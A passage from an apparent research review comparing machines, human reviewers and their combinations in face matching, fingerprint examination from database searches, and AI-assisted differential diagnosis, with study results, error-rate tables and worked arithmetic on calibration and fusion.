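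None of these experiments compared showing reviewers a number with showing them words such as "weak candidate" or "strong candidate". Reviewers might be less likely to read words as a probability, but they could also take "strong candidate" as a verdict.

### Turning a score into a probability

A displayed confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the candidates marked 80% are true matches. A similarity score isn't calibrated in this sense, and converting it to a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't make it so. Mueller and colleagues rescaled a raw score of 0.65 to 0.75, but that did not mean a 75% chance of a match.

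*PIC-Score* (2022) makes the same criticism of the usual confidence measures in face recognition and proposes a score for the probability that a match decision is correct. Its tests covered five recognition systems and four public datasets. A system could use such a score to determine when to request human help.

A simpler measure of confidence is the score's distance from the cut-off. This gives two pairs of photographs with the same score the same confidence, even if one score is much less reliable, perhaps because a photograph is poor. *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition* (2022) also accounts for the score's uncertainty and finds that the combined measure predicts errors better than distance alone.

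The probability that a candidate is a true match depends on the odds before the search as well as the evidence in the two photographs, so even a perfect measure of that evidence is not enough for a candidate list. In the earlier police example, a score 1,000 times more probable for a true match than for a wrong one left the odds of a match at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. At a passport gate where 99 out of 100 travellers are honest, the same score would raise the odds from 99 to 1 to 99,000 to 1. A display that showed "99.9%" in both places would badly mislead the police.

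A police force could calibrate its display by collecting past searches for which it later established the correct match, grouping them by the top candidate's score and counting how many of those candidates were correct. If 40 out of 200 were correct in one group, the display would show 20% for that range of scores. The force would have to establish the correct matches without relying on its reviewers' picks, because otherwise every wrong candidate they had accepted would count as correct, and the display would make later reviewers more confident in the same kind of error.

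The same score can also carry a different risk of error for different groups. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.8 produced far more false positives for Black women than for White people. If the groups are otherwise alike, a Black woman who scores just above 0.8 is therefore much more likely to be a false match than a White person with the same score. Hiding the score from reviewers would not fully solve this problem, because a threshold also determines who appears on the list. Reviewers who know this still know that everyone on the list scored high enough to count as a possible match.

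## Experiments comparing reviewer, machine and the two together

To find out whether people improve on a machine, researchers have to compare the machine alone, people alone, and people with the machine's help. The face-matching experiments that do this use single pairs of photographs, not candidate lists.

### People with an accurate aid

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five such experiments with people living in Britain, with 38 to 53 in each group. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces on their own. They then judged another 84 with the computer's verdict of "same" or "different" on the screen, except for a control group, which saw no verdicts. Half the pairs in each set were mismatches. The researchers asked participants to correct the computer whenever they thought it was wrong,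 and in four of the five experiments told them exactly how accurate it was.

The verdicts came from a real neural network that had judged all 168 pairs correctly. To give people errors to catch, the researchers reversed its verdict on some pairs, usually those with scores closest to its cut-off.

| Machine's verdicts | Machine alone | People unaided | People aided | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
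| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Accurate, and people know how accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| Accurate, but people don't know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Inaccurate, and people know it | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| Inaccurate, but people don't know it | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |
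| Wrong only on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

The last column is what people would score if they tossed a coin for each pair to choose between their own answer and the machine's. It is the average of the two accuracies.

Every accurate machine improved people's performance on the task by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups barely changed. But people using a machine were always less accurate than the machine itself, and they did no better than the coin toss.

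The aided participants overruled too many of the machine's right answers. In the first experiment, the machine made two errors in 84 pairs, while the aided participants made about 14 on average. At most two of those 14 can have come from accepting the machine's errors, so on average participants overruled at least 12 of its 82 right answers, even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time. Correcting both of the machine's errors could not have made up for this.

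People also accepted many of the machine's errors. When it wrongly called a mismatched pair "same", their accuracy on that pair was 15 points lower than without the verdict. When it wrongly called a matching pair "different", their accuracy was 5 points lower. After adjusting for changes in the control group, the drops were 12 and 10 points. These estimates are rough because the machine was wrong on only four pairs.

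In the final experiment, one group used a machine that made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly in the earlier experiments. Carragher and Hancock expected this group to beat the machine by correcting its obvious errors and following it on everything else, but the group scored 82.9% and the machine scored 90.5%. The group also improved no more than a group whose machine was wrong on the hardest pairs. Even on the easy pairs, people became less accurate when they saw a wrong verdict. The machine made eight errors and the participants about 14, so they must have overruled at least six right answers, and more if they corrected any of the machine's errors.

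People who saw the inaccurate machine's verdicts did about as well as before and much better than the coin toss, even when they were told only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They apparently noticed that it was unreliable and gave it little weight. So people can form a rough idea of how good a machine is overall, but they are poor at telling which of its verdicts are wrong.

One reason may be that people and machines find many of the same faces difficult. For matching pairs, higher scores from the network went with more correct human judgments (correlation 0.56). For mismatched pairs, higher scores went with fewer correct human judgments, but the correlation was weaker (−0.27). People may therefore have more to contribute on mismatches, where accepting an error can put an innocent person under suspicion.

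The participants were members of the public who earned £2.50 and faced no consequences for mistakes. Trained examiners might overrule fewer right answers, but many people who check faces for a living are no better at it than the public, so the results may well apply to them.

### How much of the advice people waste

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the same data to measure how efficiently people combined the machine's advice with their own view. They compared participants' results with several statistical models of joint decision-making, ranging from efficient to very inefficient. The results were closest to those of the least efficient models.

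The analysis uses signal detection theory, which measures a judge's ability to tell matches from mismatches as "sensitivity". Sensitivity is the difference between the average impressions that matches and mismatches make on the judge, divided by how much those impressions vary. A sensitivity of zero means the judge is guessing. In the experiment with similarity scores, unaided people had a sensitivity of 1.63 and the machine had 3.96.

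If two judges make independent errors and weight their evidence perfectly, their combined sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. Here that would be √(1.63² + 3.96²), or 4.28. The aided participants reached 2.52. They could not have reached 4.28 because human and machine errors overlap, but they could have reached 3.96 by copying the machine's verdict every time.

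According to the formula, perfect teamwork would have raised sensitivity only from 3.96 to 4.28, because the machine was already much better than the people.

### Who gets the most from the aid

People differ a great deal in how well they use a machine's advice. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people who trusted the machine more also gained more from it. The 160 American participants saw machine verdicts that were right on 38 of 40 pairs, and their accuracy rose from 82% to 91%.

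People who trusted the machine were also worse at catching its errors. On the pairs the machine got wrong, people were right about 78% of the time without seeing its verdicts, whether or not they trusted it. When they saw the wrong verdicts, those who trusted the machine were right 53% of the time, and those who didn't were right 67% of the time. Only 30 people said they did not trust it, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Still, it suggests that choosing staff who trust the machine could raise their average accuracy while making them a weaker safeguard against its errors.

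Fifteen people in that study got all 40 pairs right with the machine's help. People who matched or beat the machine had also tended to do better unaided, scoring 86% compared with 79% for the rest. An employer might therefore select reviewers by testing them with the machine they will use. But beating this machine took 39 right answers out of 40, so an employer using a short test could easily mistake luck for skill.

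Kokje and colleagues showed 94 people, nearly all in Germany, 48 pairs without advice and three more sets of 48 with the verdicts of a program that was right about 93% of the time. Thirty participants beat the program's accuracy on the pairs without advice. With advice, between 30 and 40 did so, depending on what the researchers had told them about the program. Most of the people who beat the program with its help might therefore have done so without it.

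The researchers described the program as 95% accurate for one set and 70% accurate for another, and gave no figure for the third. People did best on average when they had no figure, but the differences between the three conditions were small enough to be due to chance. Like Carragher and Hancock's findings, these results suggest that telling reviewers how accurate a system is does not by itself teach them when to follow it.

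The wrong verdicts here were the program's own, unlike the errors in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. People were 19 points less accurate on the face pairs the program misjudged than on the ones it judged correctly. Some of that gap may be due to the faces, since pairs that are hard for a program may also be hard for people.

### When mismatches are rare

In all of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, half the pairs were mismatches, but at a border almost everyone carries their own passport. If 10% of pairs are mismatches, a reviewer who always answers "match" is right 90% of the time and never stops an impostor, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure of whether review works.

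Mueller and colleagues used this 10% rate in their comparison of scores and verdicts. Participants knew that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, and it made no errors in this one. Its output made them more accurate, but none of the 110 participants got every pair right, because they kept overruling it.

They also became more inclined to answer "match", and so more likely to miss a mismatch. Among people who saw only verdicts, the shift appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict on a pair. It was slower and smaller among people who saw similarity scores. So asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer may not make their decisions fully independent, because what they saw on earlier pairs can still affect them.

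The verdicts may not have caused all of this bias. A group of 111 people who saw no output from the system was about as inclined to answer "match" as the group that saw verdicts. The rarity of mismatches may have caused most of the bias, and the scores may have limited it.

Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people working without a machine missed nearly 50% of mismatches when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs, and 25% when they made up half. In another of their experiments, Kokje and colleagues gave people a machine's help and set the mismatch rate at 50%, 10% or 5%. People again leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that rarity is harmless, because participants saw only four mismatches at the 10% rate and two at 5%.

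### Averaging separate judgments

Carragher and Hancock suggest that fusion may work better than letting people override the machine. In fusion, the reviewer and the machine judge each pair of faces separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018).

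The researchers gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people, including students and a group of professional face examiners from five continents. Everyone except the students had three months and could use their own tools. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers also ran four algorithms dating from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs, converted their scores to the range of the human ratings, and averaged each algorithm's score with each examiner's rating.

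The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a mismatched one. For groups of people, it shows the median.

| Judge | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Facial examiners (57 people) | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous comparisons (30) | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers (13) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners (53) | 0.76 |
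| Students (31) | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Weaker algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| Four facial examiners, averaged | 1.00 |
| One facial examiner and the best algorithm, averaged | 1.00 |

Averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' judgments. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach the same median score. Averaging also reduced highly confident errors, which are the most dangerous kind in court.

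Averaging takes account of how strongly each judge favours an answer. Suppose an examiner rates a pair −1, slightly favouring "different people", and the algorithm rates it +3. The average is +1, so the answer is "same person". If the examiner had the final say, the answer would be "different people" despite the algorithm's strong evidence. On another pair, the examiner might notice a scar and answer −3 while the algorithm gives +1. The average is then −1, so the answer is "different people". A reviewer with the power to override the algorithm could weigh the two judgments mentally, but the experiments with aided people show that they usually do this badly.

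Averaging also cancels some errors. If two judges have the same sensitivity and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies sensitivity by √(2/(1 + *r*)). The gain is 41% if their errors are independent, 15% if the correlation is 0.5, and zero if they always make the same errors.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that humans and machines have different strengths and weaknesses. The results for the older algorithms are stronger evidence of this than those for the best one, which was slightly more accurate than the typical examiner and might have been a better partner for that reason alone. The 2016 algorithm was much less accurate than a typical examiner, yet adding it to an examiner's judgment helped about as much as adding a second examiner, probably because it made different errors.

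When two judges make independent errors and their judgments are weighted equally, the average beats the better judge only if the weaker one has at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. The 2015 algorithm had roughly a third of the typical examiner's sensitivity, and averaging the two brought no improvement. Carragher and Hancock's unaided participants had about 41% of the sensitivity of their most accurate machine, so a plain average would have done about as well as the machine alone. A rule that gave the machine more weight might have done slightly better.

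The perfect median score does not show that fusion eliminates errors, because only eight of the 20 pairs showed different people, far too few to measure how often rare false matches occur. The area under the curve also does not depend on a particular cut-off. An organisation using fusion would have to choose how high the average must be to count as a match, and that choice would determine how many innocent people it wrongly identified. As Carragher and Hancock point out, it would also need a way for reviewers to report absurd errors, because software can occasionally match people who are obviously different.

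Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2017. The networks tested made no errors on the 168 pairs in Carragher and Hancock's study or the 160 in Mueller and colleagues' study, though people found many of these pairs difficult. If a machine gets every pair right, overriding its answers or averaging them with a person's can't improve its accuracy. Fusion probably helps more where machines still make errors, such as on poor video. Phillips and colleagues used roughly frontal photographs and called for tests on low-quality images and video.

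### From pairs to lists

Reviewers probably tend to overrule right answers and accept wrong ones with candidate lists, as they do with pairs. The percentages measured on pairs don't apply to lists, partly because a reviewer who wrongly rejects the true match on a list may still pick somebody else.

A face search without a threshold also performs differently from the machines in these experiments. Every one of those machines could return "different", but the search cannot return "none", so a reviewer has much more room to improve on it.

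To use fusion on a list, reviewers would rate every candidate without seeing ranks or scores. A rule would then combine each rating with the software's score and return no match if the best result was too low. The gain might be smaller than Phillips and colleagues found, because they chose pairs that were hard for people and for older algorithms, not pairs that the tested algorithms had picked as lookalikes. Every face on a candidate list has a high score from the same software, so the scores do less to separate the true match from the rest. A second algorithm that makes different errors might help more, though none of these experiments tested one on lists.

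### The average across many tasks

Humans and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, in many tasks besides face matching. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect.

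MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the researchers work, announced that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work. Choosing a face from a list and choosing a diagnosis are both decisions. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice about it. In experiments with faces, Mueller and colleagues found that people who did better unaided made better use of the machine, but Carragher and Hancock found no such relationship in their first experiment.

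Vaccaro and colleagues' standard is high enough that a combination can be much better than people alone and still count as a loss. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, for example, people scored 8 points higher with the machine's help than without it, but 14 points lower than the machine alone. A police force that gives such a machine to reviewers who previously worked without one should expect fewer errors, but a force that already has the machine should expect more errors if it adds reviewers who can overrule it.

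The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If pairing a person with a more accurate AI still gives less accurate results than the AI alone, human review that was useful then may now do harm, unless the reviewers have information that the AI lacks.

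## Error rates of fingerprint examiners working from database searches

Unlike most participants in the face experiments, who were members of the public, fingerprint examiners have years of training. Several large studies gave examiners wrong candidates from real database searches, and they accepted very few as matches. This is the strongest evidence that a human reviewer can catch the errors of a database search. But in another test, which used two unusually similar pairs of prints, about a fifth of the answers were false identifications.

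### How an examiner reaches an answer

A print from a crime scene, which examiners call a latent print, is often small, smudged or distorted. As in a face search, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) returns a list of candidates, and an examiner reviews them.

American examiners generally follow a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), which Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) describe in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*. In the analysis, the examiner looks at the crime-scene print alone and decides whether it has enough usable detail. If it doesn't, the answer is "no value" and the examination ends. Otherwise, the examiner compares it with a candidate's print and evaluates the result as an identification (the same source), an exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive. Another examiner may then verify the conclusion.

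ACE-V does not specify how many features must agree for an identification. *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, the draft instructions for a test of American examiners, uses a standard definition that requires the prints to correspond so strongly that the examiner would be surprised to find a print from another source with the same features in the same places. Examiners can reasonably differ about what would surprise them. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute examiners' disagreements partly to the images and partly to each examiner's implicit threshold.

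The professional guidelines in force in 2011 required verification for identifications but made it optional for exclusions and inconclusive answers. According to Quigley-McBride and Blackall, current standards accept both blind verification and verification by someone who knows the first examiner's conclusion.

### The 2011 baseline

After the FBI misidentified a print from the 2004 Madrid bombings (the Mayfield case), a review committee at its laboratory recommended testing examiners' accuracy. The FBI and Noblis, a research company, ran a black-box study, which records examiners' answers but not how they reached them. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) published the results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*.

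The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 520 true matches and 224 non-matches. For the non-matches, the researchers chose difficult comparisons from searches of the FBI's database, which then covered 58 million people.

Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches. Although 85% of examiners made at least one erroneous exclusion in the test, 65% said they were unaware of having made one since their training. As with the passport staff, length of experience did not predict accuracy.

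No two examiners made the same false identification, even though more than 20 people judged a typical pair. For five of the six pairs involved, a large majority correctly excluded the candidate. A blind second examiner would therefore probably have caught these errors.

Erroneous exclusions were more likely to recur. If examiners made them independently, two examiners would both exclude the same true match about 0.56% of the time (7.5% of 7.5%). Ulery and colleagues put the figure at 0.85%. It was higher because many examiners wrongly excluded some of the same true matches, often when distortion made the ridges seem to flow differently. Blind verification could still remove most of these errors, but few laboratories check every exclusion because they make so many.

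These are estimates of what blind verification could achieve, based on separate answers to the same pairs. In *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, Gardner, Kelley and Pan found that the verification procedures people actually used in a commercial test did little to reduce errors.

### A database more than twice as large

By 2021, the FBI's database covered about 128 million people, or 1.28 billion fingers, and its search software had improved greatly. The FBI and Noblis therefore expected the highest-ranking wrong candidates to look more like the crime-scene print, and ran a new study to see whether examiners would make more mistakes.

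*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) divides these into 2,830 responses to true matches and 11,394 to non-matches, and notes that the examiners did not know the proportion of each.

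| Answer | True matches | Non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 2011 rates left out prints that examiners judged of no value. Leaving them out here too gives about 0.24% false identifications and 5% erroneous exclusions, compared with 0.1% and 7.5% in the 2011 study.

One participant made most of the false identifications. If there were about 23 in total (0.2% of 11,394), this person made at least a dozen in roughly 80 non-matching comparisons. The other 155 examiners together made at most 11, a rate of about 0.1% or less. A laboratory that employed this examiner would have a serious problem that would not show in the overall average.

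No second examiner repeated any of the false identifications, although about 75 people judged each non-matching pair. Other examiners repeated 15% of the erroneous exclusions. The 2011 estimates imply a similar figure, about 11% (0.85 divided by 7.5), if both percentages measure the chance that a second examiner makes the same mistake.

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased false identifications, and suggest that agencies' precautions may be working. An identification in this study has a likelihood ratio of roughly 300 (62.6 divided by 0.2), even though the non-matches came from a search designed to find similar prints. The examiners were evidently using details that the search software had not fully accounted for. Their caution also meant that more than a third of the true matches did not lead to an identification.

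Better software may also have made part of the job easier. In *Next Generation Identification system*, Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022) report on the FBI's own tests of its current search system. When the first candidate scored at least 1,200 points above the second, it was the true match in 99.3% of trials. The FBI's examiners now compare fewer candidates per search.

### Two pairs that fooled many examiners

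Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, report far higher error rates. Examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies took a mandatory online proficiency test that included two close non-matches. In these pairs, the examiners saw eight points that agreed, followed by one that didn't.

False identifications made up 17 of 107 answers (15.9%) for one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1%) for the other. The examiners' comments suggest that most of those who made the error failed to notice any important difference. Some noticed differences but often dismissed them as unimportant artifacts of the prints.

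Even if every true match had led to an identification, these error rates would give likelihood ratios of only about 6 and 4. Many examiners also made the same mistake. If one agency had wrongly identified the second pair and sent it to another of the 96 for blind verification, the second agency would have had a 27% chance of making the same error.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The choice of prints probably explains most of the gap. The FBI studies averaged over hundreds of non-matches from database searches, while Koehler and Liu used two pairs that were known or expected to be deceptive. One of these pairs had already misled people in earlier research. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reports that 11 of 124 examiners (9%) wrongly called it a match in a 2013 study, as did 3 of 29 (10%) in a later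 one. The 15.9% in Koehler and Liu's test was higher, but all three rates are far above those in the FBI studies.

The three results for the same pair could differ because of chance, the respondents or the test format. Koehler and Liu's test was mandatory, so it included agencies that might not have volunteered for research. It also discouraged "inconclusive" answers, as Chinese casework does. An examiner with doubts about the ninth point was therefore under pressure to decide, while an American examiner could answer "inconclusive" and avoid an error.

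The treatment of inconclusive answers can't explain the whole gap. Fewer than 125 answers counted towards each rate, but even if all the missing agencies had avoided the error, the rates would still be 13.6% and 21.6%.

Examiners can also make few false identifications when they have no "inconclusive" option. Eldridge and colleagues had examiners choose between "same source" and two kinds of "different sources", and cropped the prints to hide obvious differences. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each case and made very few false identifications, but they knew that the study was about close non-matches and were probably on their guard. In another study, described by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, 56 experts had to choose between "match" and "non-match". Half of the pairs were close non-matches, and the experts were right 91% of the time. They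 could often tell when they were likely to be wrong, which suggests that an "inconclusive" option would have prevented some mistakes.

The FBI studies also suggest that such deceptive pairs are rare. About 75 people judged each non-match in the 2022 study, so a pair as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's should have produced around 16 false identifications, but no pair produced more than one. If the 151 non-matching pairs were typical of what the database returns, probably fewer than about 2% of non-matches are that deceptive to American examiners working under those conditions.

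That could still allow a substantial number of errors. The crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, ran 11,812 searches in 2018, according to CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University. If only one search in 1,000 returned such a pair, the laboratory's examiners would see about 12 a year.

### What critics and defenders conclude

Defenders of fingerprint evidence rely heavily on the black-box studies. In 2016, partly because of the 2011 black-box study, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology declared fingerprint analysis scientifically valid, but warned that its false positive rate was probably higher than many jurors expected. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes how the 2011 study still influences the justice system's view of forensic testimony.

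Quigley-McBride and Blackall accept that examiners can be very accurate, but object that the field has no standard method that an error rate could apply to. Two examiners may both follow ACE-V yet require very different amounts of agreement before making an identification. Quigley-McBride and Blackall also point out that a single research group produced much of the evidence. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticises the assumption that a well-designed study can establish an error rate for a whole discipline.

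Koehler and Liu conclude that an identification may be weaker evidence than people think when the risk of a close non-match is high. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which supports public defenders, advises lawyers to consider Koehler and Liu's results, particularly when a database search identified the suspect. This is sensible advice, because the 0.2% rate is a reasonable guide to the average non-match in the 2022 study, but not to a non-match that agrees with the crime-scene print at eight points.

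### How to count "inconclusive"

A low error rate can also reflect how often examiners decline to decide. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the 2011 rates in several ways:

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate on non-matches | Error rate on true matches |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.1% | 7.5% |
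| Left out | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Counted as an error | 21% | 55% |

Some researchers regard inconclusive answers as potential errors, since each pair of prints has a right answer and other examiners may have found it. Others say that an inconclusive answer can't be wrong because the examiner has made no claim about the source. Luby and Kadane propose a compromise based on who gives these answers. They attribute inconclusive answers to the prints if everyone finds the same pairs inconclusive, and to the examiners if a few of them call almost everything inconclusive.

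To separate the effect of the examiners from that of the prints, researchers compared how much the rate of inconclusive answers varied between examiners and between pairs of prints. They attributed only 6.5% of the inconclusive answers on true matches, and 15.5% on non-matches, to the examiners. Most of the inconclusive answers in the 2011 study therefore seem to have been due to the prints.

An inconclusive answer about a wrong candidate usually protects an innocent person well enough, because it doesn't identify anyone. It becomes riskier if detectives treat it as a partial match. In the 2011 study, examiners could call a comparison inconclusive but note corresponding features. Of the pairs they put in this category, 80.6% were true matches, compared with 99.8% of the pairs they identified as matches, so nearly one in five such leads would have pointed to the wrong finger.

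More seriously, examiners may answer "inconclusive" in a test when they would make an identification in a real case. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that researchers have limited information about how examiners set their thresholds in casework.

### Volunteers, known tests and single pairs

Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, and participation in the 2022 study was voluntary. Examiners who doubted their ability may have stayed away, although the promise of anonymity should have made this less likely. The 2022 participants left about 9% of their assigned comparisons unfinished. All participants knew they were being tested, which Quigley-McBride and Blackall say may make examiners more reluctant to declare a match.

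In both studies, examiners saw one pair of prints at a time. In casework, an examiner may see a ranked list, and Dror and Wertheim found that a print's position on the list affects examiners' errors. A list also gives examiners more chances to make a false identification.

An error rate for single pairs can't be used as an error rate for searches. Suppose an examiner compares ten candidates in each of 100 searches, and 20 of the lists include the true match. At the rates in the 2022 study, the examiner would correctly identify 12 or 13 people and wrongly identify about two of the other 980 candidates, so roughly one identification in seven would be wrong. The real proportion is probably much lower, because candidates further down the list are easier to reject, one participant made most of the errors behind the 0.2% rate, and laboratories normally verify identifications.

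### A blind test with real searches

The Houston laboratory avoided some of these problems by mixing test prints into its examiners' ordinary work. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley analysed the results in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (2021), and CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises them. Over about two years, the laboratory's quality division submitted 376 prints in 144 fake cases. Examiners decided whether each print was good enough to search, ran the search and reviewed the candidates.

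The examiners made no false identifications, but they concluded that 41% of the prints had no match, although the source was in the database. In all but two of these roughly 150 cases, the search had failed to return the right person. The examiners were therefore correct to reject everyone on the list, but the laboratory's answer was still wrong.

These lists, about 150 in all, are good evidence that examiners can avoid choosing the closest candidate when none is a match, even when they don't know they are being tested. However, the lists come from only one laboratory, and with so few of them the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%. Even 2% would be a small fraction of the rates in the face-list experiments.

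The search itself was much less reliable. It put the right source in the top ten only 41.7% of the time, when the quality of the prints suggested that it should have managed about 53%. Results were worst for the prints that a quality-rating program scored lowest:

| Print quality | Correct | Missed match | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (133 prints) | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| "Bad" (114 prints) | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
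| "Ugly" (126 prints) | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

Even among the good prints, the examiners missed more than a quarter of the matches. A test using only pairs of prints would have revealed almost none of these misses, because the researchers would have supplied the candidate that the search left out. Blind verification of the same lists would not have helped either.

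## Experiments with ranked lists in diagnosis, hiring and the rating of AI outputs

Face and fingerprint examiners mostly work from the same images as the software. Doctors, recruiters and fact-checkers can also draw on other knowledge. A doctor may have treated a rare disease before, and a fact-checker can look for a better source. This should make it easier for them to catch the software's errors. In experiments, the extra knowledge sometimes helps, but people still tend to follow wrong suggestions.

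### A ranked list for hard medical cases

When several diseases could explain a patient's symptoms, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, which lists the possibilities from most to least likely. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test whether AMIE, a language model developed at Google, could improve these lists.

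Two doctors from a group of 20 Americans read each case. Each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and reference works, while the other could also consult AMIE. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), the doctors using AMIE began by asking it for its ten most likely diagnoses and could then ask follow-up questions. Specialists who had read the full case report judged the lists.

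| Who made the list | Right diagnosis in first place | Right diagnosis anywhere in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped more than the table suggests, because the doctors who used it had started with weaker lists. After they consulted AMIE, 73 lists gained the right diagnosis and 11 lost it. With search, 37 lists gained it and 12 lost it.

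But doctors using AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first barely more often than doctors using search. AMIE mainly helped them think of the right disease, not choose it. A doctor who can list ten diseases can add AMIE's suggestion without dropping any of their own, so a wrong suggestion does little damage. A face reviewer who has to name one person can't hedge this way. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a list can broaden a doctor's thinking than that a doctor can catch its errors.

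The doctors also saw scans and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE received only text. Doctors with AMIE therefore had more information than AMIE alone, but their lists contained the right diagnosis in about 22 fewer cases. The doctors' shorter lists do not explain the gap, since AMIE scored just as well when McDuff and colleagues counted only as many of its diagnoses as the doctors had given. Some doctors probably left out a right diagnosis that AMIE had suggested or would have suggested if asked. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments also did worse than the machine alone.

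These cases involve rare or puzzling diseases, and the journal's write-ups contain enough clues for a specialist to work out the answer. A doctor meeting a new patient has no such summary and must decide what to ask and which tests to order. AMIE dates from 2023 and today's models are much stronger, so a doctor may now have less to add to a model's list, at least when both work from a written case.

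### When the right diagnosis is missing

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested what happens when the list omits the right answer. They gave 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 16 written histories of real patients. An AI system had produced ten possible diagnoses for each patient, and the researchers chose the cases so that half of these lists contained the right one. Only eleven of the doctors saw the lists. All 22 had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and the researchers marked a case correct if any of the three was right.

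| AI's list | Correct answers from doctors who saw the list | Correct answers from doctors who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Omitted the right diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The lists seem to have raised the doctors' accuracy when they contained the right diagnosis and lowered it when they did not, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Neither effect was statistically significant. If both are real, a system's lists would have to contain the right diagnosis more than about 41% of the time to improve accuracy overall. At 80%, they would raise it by between 7 and 8 percentage points.

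Doctors who never saw the lists also did far worse on the cases where the AI had missed the right diagnosis. The lists can't have misled them, so these cases must have been harder for both doctors and the AI. As with faces, human reviewers did worst on the cases where the AI most needed correcting.

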